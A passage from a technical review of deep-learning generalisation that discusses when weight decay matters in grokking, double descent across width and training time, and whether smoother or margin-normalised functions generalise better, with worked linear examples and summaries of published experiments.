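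Feng and colleagues then stopped weight decay at different times in small networks trained on MNIST, and continued training until the loss was low. The gap between test and training loss shrank as they extended decay, but stopped improving once decay lasted about 200 epochs. By then the equivalent weight changes had also levelled off. They suggest that the loss gradient balanced decay by this point, so the weights had nearly stopped shrinking. This would explain why further decay did little, without assuming that the network had passed a sensitive early period.

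The size of an equivalent weight change is proportional to how much the layer's weighted sums differ between a test image and its training partner. Decay therefore made this layer respond less to small differences between images, which is a kind of smoothing. But the result applies to one layer, not to the slope of the whole network. The runs also ended when the training loss reached a low threshold, so they do not cover a long drift after the fit.

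### Changing decay during the delay

In grokking, weight decay can matter long after the network fits its training data. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, ran the most detailed test of when it matters. They saved a network's full state at many points between fitting and generalisation. They then started ten new runs from each saved state, raised or lowered weight decay by various amounts for 500 epochs, and restored its original strength. The experiment covered 70 original runs on three tasks and almost 240,000 altered runs.

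In the main task, a network had to decide whether two numbers were both even or both odd. One network fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600. Changing weight decay before about epoch 5,000 could make it generalise earlier or later, but the effect didn't consistently depend on the direction or size of the change. After about epoch 5,500, stronger decay reliably made it generalise earlier and weaker decay made it generalise later, with larger changes having larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance when this pattern appeared.

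Lin and Wang also tested whether the altered and original networks reached similar solutions by measuring the test loss along the straight line between their weights, taken at the same test accuracy. After early changes in decay, the loss often rose sharply along this line, which suggests that early decay can affect which solution the network finds. After later changes, the loss hardly rose, so later decay mostly affects when the network reaches its solution.

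In the main task, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value when the network fitted the training data for most of the delay, because the loss gradient balanced decay. The norm began to fall steadily only around the time the test loss improved, so a slow fall in the norm cannot explain why the response to decay became orderly. Changes in the norm could still help explain the response itself, because each temporary change in decay upsets this balance and can change the norm for a while.

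These runs were not typical of the task, however. Only 177 of 1,000 networks reached 95% test accuracy, and 105 of those also improved sharply after a long delay. Lin and Wang used the first 30 of these 105. In the other two tasks, sparse parity and modular addition, the norm fell more clearly before generalisation, but the orderly response still appeared. Temporary changes in an L1 penalty had a similar effect, so the pattern is not specific to weight decay.

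Decay seems to matter much less once a network has generalised. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that removing decay from a model that had already generalised on sequences of nested brackets lowered its accuracy by only 0.009. Decay still changed how the model represented nesting depth, which was easier to recover with a linear formula after the researchers removed decay. Late changes to the weights can therefore reorganise a network internally with almost no effect on its performance.

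The learning rate helps explain why late decay matters in grokking but did so little for the image classifiers. In grokking experiments it usually stays constant. In Lin and Wang's main task, with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 5, decay acting alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e every 200 steps, and there was time for this to happen more than 20 times between epoch 5,000 and generalisation. In the main image experiments, decay that began at epoch 100 did not have time to shrink the weights by that factor even once.

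The other difference is how much the network still has to learn after it fits its training data. An image classifier develops many useful features while fitting, and Golatkar and colleagues' networks had a test error of only about 7% even when decay started too late to help. A grokking network can fit its data perfectly while its test accuracy is still at chance, so most of its useful learning happens later.

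## Whether smoother functions generalise better

A network's function could become smoother and do better on new data after the network has fitted its training data, without one change causing the other. The most direct study of slopes and test error compares networks of different widths and relies on double descent, in which test error falls as networks get larger, rises near the size at which they can just fit the training data, and falls again beyond that size.

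### Double descent in three linear models

Suppose the true rule is f = x₁. One training example has inputs (1, 0, 0) and the correct label, 1. The other has inputs (1, 0.1, 1) and is wrongly labelled 1.5 instead of 1. The first of three linear models uses only x₁, the second uses x₁ and x₂, and the third uses all three inputs. Each starts from zero weights and is trained by gradient descent on the squared loss.

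| Number of weights | Fits both examples | Slope | Expected squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Yes | 5.10 | 25 |
| 3 | Yes | 1.12 | 0.25 |

The errors are for new inputs that are independent standard normals. With one weight, the model's fit is a compromise between the two answers. With two, it can fit the wrong answer only by giving x₂ a weight of 5. With three, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, which spreads the correction over x₂ and x₃.

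In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers. They define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. Test error peaks when this number is close to the number of training examples, so more data can make a network worse by bringing it closer to the peak. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

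The peak was highest when the researchers replaced some training labels with random ones. With correct labels, ResNets still showed a peak on CIFAR-100 but only a plateau on CIFAR-10. Most of the effects disappear if training stops when error on held-out data is lowest. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), this may be why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

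### Slopes in narrow and wide networks

Gamba and colleagues measured slopes across the double descent curve. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s at every base width (the number of features in the first layer) from 1 to 64. They randomised 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and left the CIFAR-100 labels unchanged. To isolate the effect of width, they used SGD with momentum and a constant learning rate, without weight decay or batch normalisation. The convolutional networks trained for 500 epochs and the ResNets for 4,000.

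On CIFAR-10, the smallest networks that classified every training image correctly had width 14 for the convolutional networks and width 5 for the ResNets. As width increased, the typical slope at the training points (the root mean square of the local slopes) and the test error both rose until about these widths and then fell. Vision transformers of different sizes showed the same pattern. In translation models, the slope of the loss was measured instead of the slope of the output, and it also peaked near the smallest size that fits the training data.

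Growing scores probably don't explain why the wider networks had gentler slopes. These networks fitted the data sooner, so their scores had more time to grow, which would normally make the slopes steeper. The product of the layers' spectral norms also peaked near the same width. The results are good evidence that networks with gentler slopes tend to generalise better than others that fit the same data.

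The comparison does not show that the gentler slopes caused the better results. The distance the weights moved from their starting values, relative to their initial size, also peaked at the same width in most layers. The comparison would therefore support an explanation based on this distance about as well as one based on slopes. A wide network may simply have more ways to fit wrong labels without disturbing what it has learned from the correct ones.

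Each row of the table describes a different model at the end of its training, so the comparison across widths also does not show that any network became smoother during training. In the three linear models, the slope equals the weight norm, which gradient flow from zero weights never reduces. The three-weight model ends with a gentler slope than the two-weight model, but both slopes rise throughout training.

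The same was true of the real networks. Gamba and colleagues found that slopes rose over training at every width:

- Networks much too small to fit the data soon stopped improving, and their slopes levelled off.
- Near the width that just fits the data, slopes kept rising as the networks slowly fitted the last examples, and test error rose with them.
- Much wider networks fitted the data quickly, and their slopes rose only slowly afterwards.

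In the wide networks, test error fell, rose and then fell again while the slopes only increased, so a fall in the raw slopes at the training points cannot explain the second fall in error. The slopes did grow at different rates in different phases, and these rates changed along with test error. Gamba and colleagues suggest that changes in slope from one input to the next may matter more than the slopes themselves, but they left this for later work. The late improvement could still involve slopes that vary less between inputs, or slopes that fall relative to the gaps between scores.

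### Why test error can fall twice during training

Nakkiran and colleagues use the same measure of complexity to explain double descent over training time. Longer training lets a network fit more examples, so a large network can pass through the point where it just fits its data. This explains where the peak in test error should be, but not why the network improves afterwards.

One proposal is that training first fits the data and only then moves to simpler functions. *Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes this in Bayesian terms. In its account, test error first falls because the network finds functions that fit the data better. Once the data are fitted, test error falls again because training selects functions with higher prior probability, meaning those that training favours regardless of the data.

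In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah objected that a Bayesian learner uses the prior from the beginning. evhub replied that current training methods may give too little weight to their built-in biases compared with fitting the data. Shah accepted that a prior that took effect only after the fit would explain the second fall, but said the delay needed explaining.

The same objection applies to weight decay, which acts at every step, so it is unclear why it should help only after the fit. The two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues explains the delay by showing that the effect of weak decay becomes noticeable only during the slow drift after the fit.

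That answer does not explain the experiments, because both Nakkiran and colleagues and Gamba and colleagues saw the second fall without weight decay. Nakkiran and colleagues also saw it in a convolutional network with weight decay, so the effect does not require decay, and decay did not remove it in that network. Some other built-in preference of training could be responsible. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) proposes that the patterns that generalise best are also slower to learn, which would explain the delay even if no preference starts late in training.

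Wrong labels offer a more specific explanation of double descent over training time. Every setting in which Nakkiran and colleagues report it had random labels, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) finds that it disappears when the wrong labels are removed. *Forget Me Not* (2025) reports that most examples a network memorises late in training have correct labels. In this explanation, test error rises while the network memorises wrong labels and falls again as it learns difficult but correct examples.

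The two papers disagree on some details. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, wrongly labelled examples influenced the final layer's updates more than correctly labelled ones did during the recovery, so it is unclear how much of the second fall comes from learning difficult examples.

In a linear model, such examples can produce a second fall without any smoothing. Suppose the true rule is f = x₁ + 10x₂. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and both correct answers are 1, but the first is recorded as 1.5. Training starts from zero weights and minimises half the sum of the squared errors. The second input is a tenth the size of the first, so the model learns the second example 100 times more slowly.

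| Training time | Average squared error against the correct answers | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| 4.5 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 10.0 |

The error rises between times 1.1 and 4.5 because the model fits the wrong answer. It then falls because the model slowly learns the other example, which requires a large weight on x₂. The slope increases almost sevenfold during the second fall. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites a more general analysis in which wrong labels and different learning speeds cause double descent over time in linear models.

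### When the gentlest fit is wrong

Smoothness helps only if the correct answers change gradually between inputs that the network treats as similar. Addition modulo 97 can violate this condition. Suppose the training data include 50 + 10 = 60 and 50 + 12 = 62. A classifier that interpolates its scores linearly between these examples gives 60 and 62 equal scores at 50 + 11, and gives the correct answer, 61, a score of zero.

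Treating the answer as a number instead of a class fixes this case but not others. In addition modulo 97, the answers to 50 + 46 and 50 + 48 are 96 and 1, so a straight line between them gives 48.5 for 50 + 47, but the correct answer is 0. To classify neighbouring numbers clearly, the scores must change quickly along the number line. If each correct answer must outscore its neighbours by at least m, the difference between two neighbouring answers' scores must change by at least 2m from one number to the next.

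There are no inputs between the number symbols, so researchers can measure slopes only with respect to the embeddings, whose scale is arbitrary. A network can also place 3 and 4 far apart in the embedding space and put numbers that are far apart on the number line close together. Its function might then be smooth over the embeddings, but this smoothness would result from the network having found a useful arrangement of the numbers and would not explain how it found that arrangement.

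Functions of continuous inputs can also need steep slopes. If the true rule is f(x) = 10x, no accurate network can have a slope much below 10 on average. In the regression example where the true rule was 2x₁, weight decay eventually moved the model past the right weights, and its slope kept falling while its error rose. In a comment on evhub's post, John Maxwell notes that a function can be simple to describe without being smooth, as a tall square wave is, so a method that favours smooth functions need not favour those with short descriptions.

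A function can also have a low average slope when it has only memorised its training data. Suppose a function of ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, is zero except for 100 separate cone-shaped spikes, one centred on each training point, and the training answers are all 1. If each spike has height 1 and radius 0.1, the slope inside it is 10, but the spikes occupy so little space that the average squared slope over the whole region is about 0.0000026. The function fits all 100 training answers but outputs zero almost everywhere else.

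Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, show that certain models built from products of one-variable functions can fit data perfectly in this way. They therefore penalise the slope only in small boxes around the training points. The models built from splines (curves made of joined polynomial pieces) performed best with this penalty on all six small data sets they tested.

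Karakasis and Sidiropoulos also trained neural networks with one or two hidden layers, with and without a penalty on slopes at the training points. Penalised networks did best on only two of the six data sets. Among networks that fitted the training data closely, penalised ones did better on three. On a protein data set, the best network that fitted closely had no slope penalty, and its error was about twice that of the best network overall (0.533 against 0.263). The data sets had at most 260 training examples, so small differences between methods mean little. Still, if gentle slopes at the training points were enough for good generalisation, the penalty should have helped more consistently. They also cite work by Gouk and colleagues in which enforcing limits on the Lipschitz constant improved generalisation, so direct smoothing can help in some settings.

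Some assumption of smoothness is unavoidable, however. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) proves this by adding a bump to a network's function. The bump and its slope are zero at every training point, and its height depends on the network's weights. The original and altered networks follow exactly the same path during training, with the same training losses, but their outputs at a new input change by different amounts. Nothing measured at the training points can distinguish the two networks, so anyone making a prediction about new inputs has to assume that such bumps are absent. The theorem does not imply that the smoothest fit is the best one.

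### Slopes relative to the gaps between scores

For classifiers, a fairer measure is the margin-normalised slope, which is the slope divided by the gap between the correct score and the best wrong one. Suppose classifier A has a gap of 1 at some input, and the gap can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. The input must then move at least 0.5 before the decision changes. If classifier B has a gap of 20 that can change by at most 10 per unit, the input must move at least 2. B is five times as steep, but its decision is more stable. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change this measure.

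The ranking can reverse in the same way for modular addition. Suppose again that the second number can vary continuously, and give each possible answer a score that depends on its distance from the true sum. If the score is a cosine wave that completes one cycle over 97 numbers, its slope is never above 0.065, but the correct answer scores only 0.0021 more than its neighbours. If the score is instead the sum of 48 waves, with 1 to 48 cycles over the same range, its slope reaches about 66 and the gap is 48.5. The single wave's maximum slope is about a thousand times smaller, but it is more than 20 times larger once each slope is divided by the corresponding gap.

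Generalisation bounds use similar ratios. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) proves a bound on test error that grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms divided by the gap. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the same trade-off in more recent bounds, which are lower when weights are small and gaps are large. Without the gap in the formula, shrinking all the scores would be enough to improve such a bound. But the product of spectral norms can be so far above the real slope that the bound may guarantee almost nothing about a real network.

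In *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024) derived a bound on test error that grows with the network's geometric complexity, an average squared slope, normalised by the gap. They examined it for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with both original and random labels. This bound is closer to the claim about smoothness than one based on weights, but it only limits how high the test error can be, so a network with a lower bound may not have a lower test error.

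The choice of gap also matters, because one badly fitted example can determine the smallest gap in the training set. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) instead compares the weight norm with the gap that 90% of examples exceed.

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) tested how well such measures follow test error when training changes slightly. They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and tracked the path norm, an upper bound on slopes, alone and divided by the gap. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted all its training data around epoch 27, and both measures then drifted down. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fitted the data around epoch 114, and both measures kept rising afterwards. With Adam at 0.001, both fell sharply before the network fitted the data and rose moderately afterwards. Test error stayed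 on a similar scale in all three cases.

They found similar instability when they varied the number of training images from 100 to 50,000. With SGD, the path norm fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the higher learning rate, it was about a million times smaller for small training sets and did not consistently rise or fall as the set grew. Dividing by the gap did not remove these differences. A fall in the normalised path norm after the fit is therefore weak evidence that a network is about to generalise better, and a rise is weak evidence of the opposite.

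These results are stronger evidence against norm-based measures than against smoothness. Zhang and Louis prove a result similar to Li and Arora's, that two training runs of a scale-invariant network can produce the same function with very different weight norms. The path norm can differ enormously between such runs, but the measured slopes would be identical.

They recommend measures based on the function instead of the weights. One is the probability that a network with random weights computes a function that fits the training data. In their tests, a bound based on an approximation to this probability ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty and followed the fall in test error as the training sets grew. But the bound depends only on the architecture and the data, so it cannot show whether a change late in training, such as weight decay or smoothing, improved a particular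 network.
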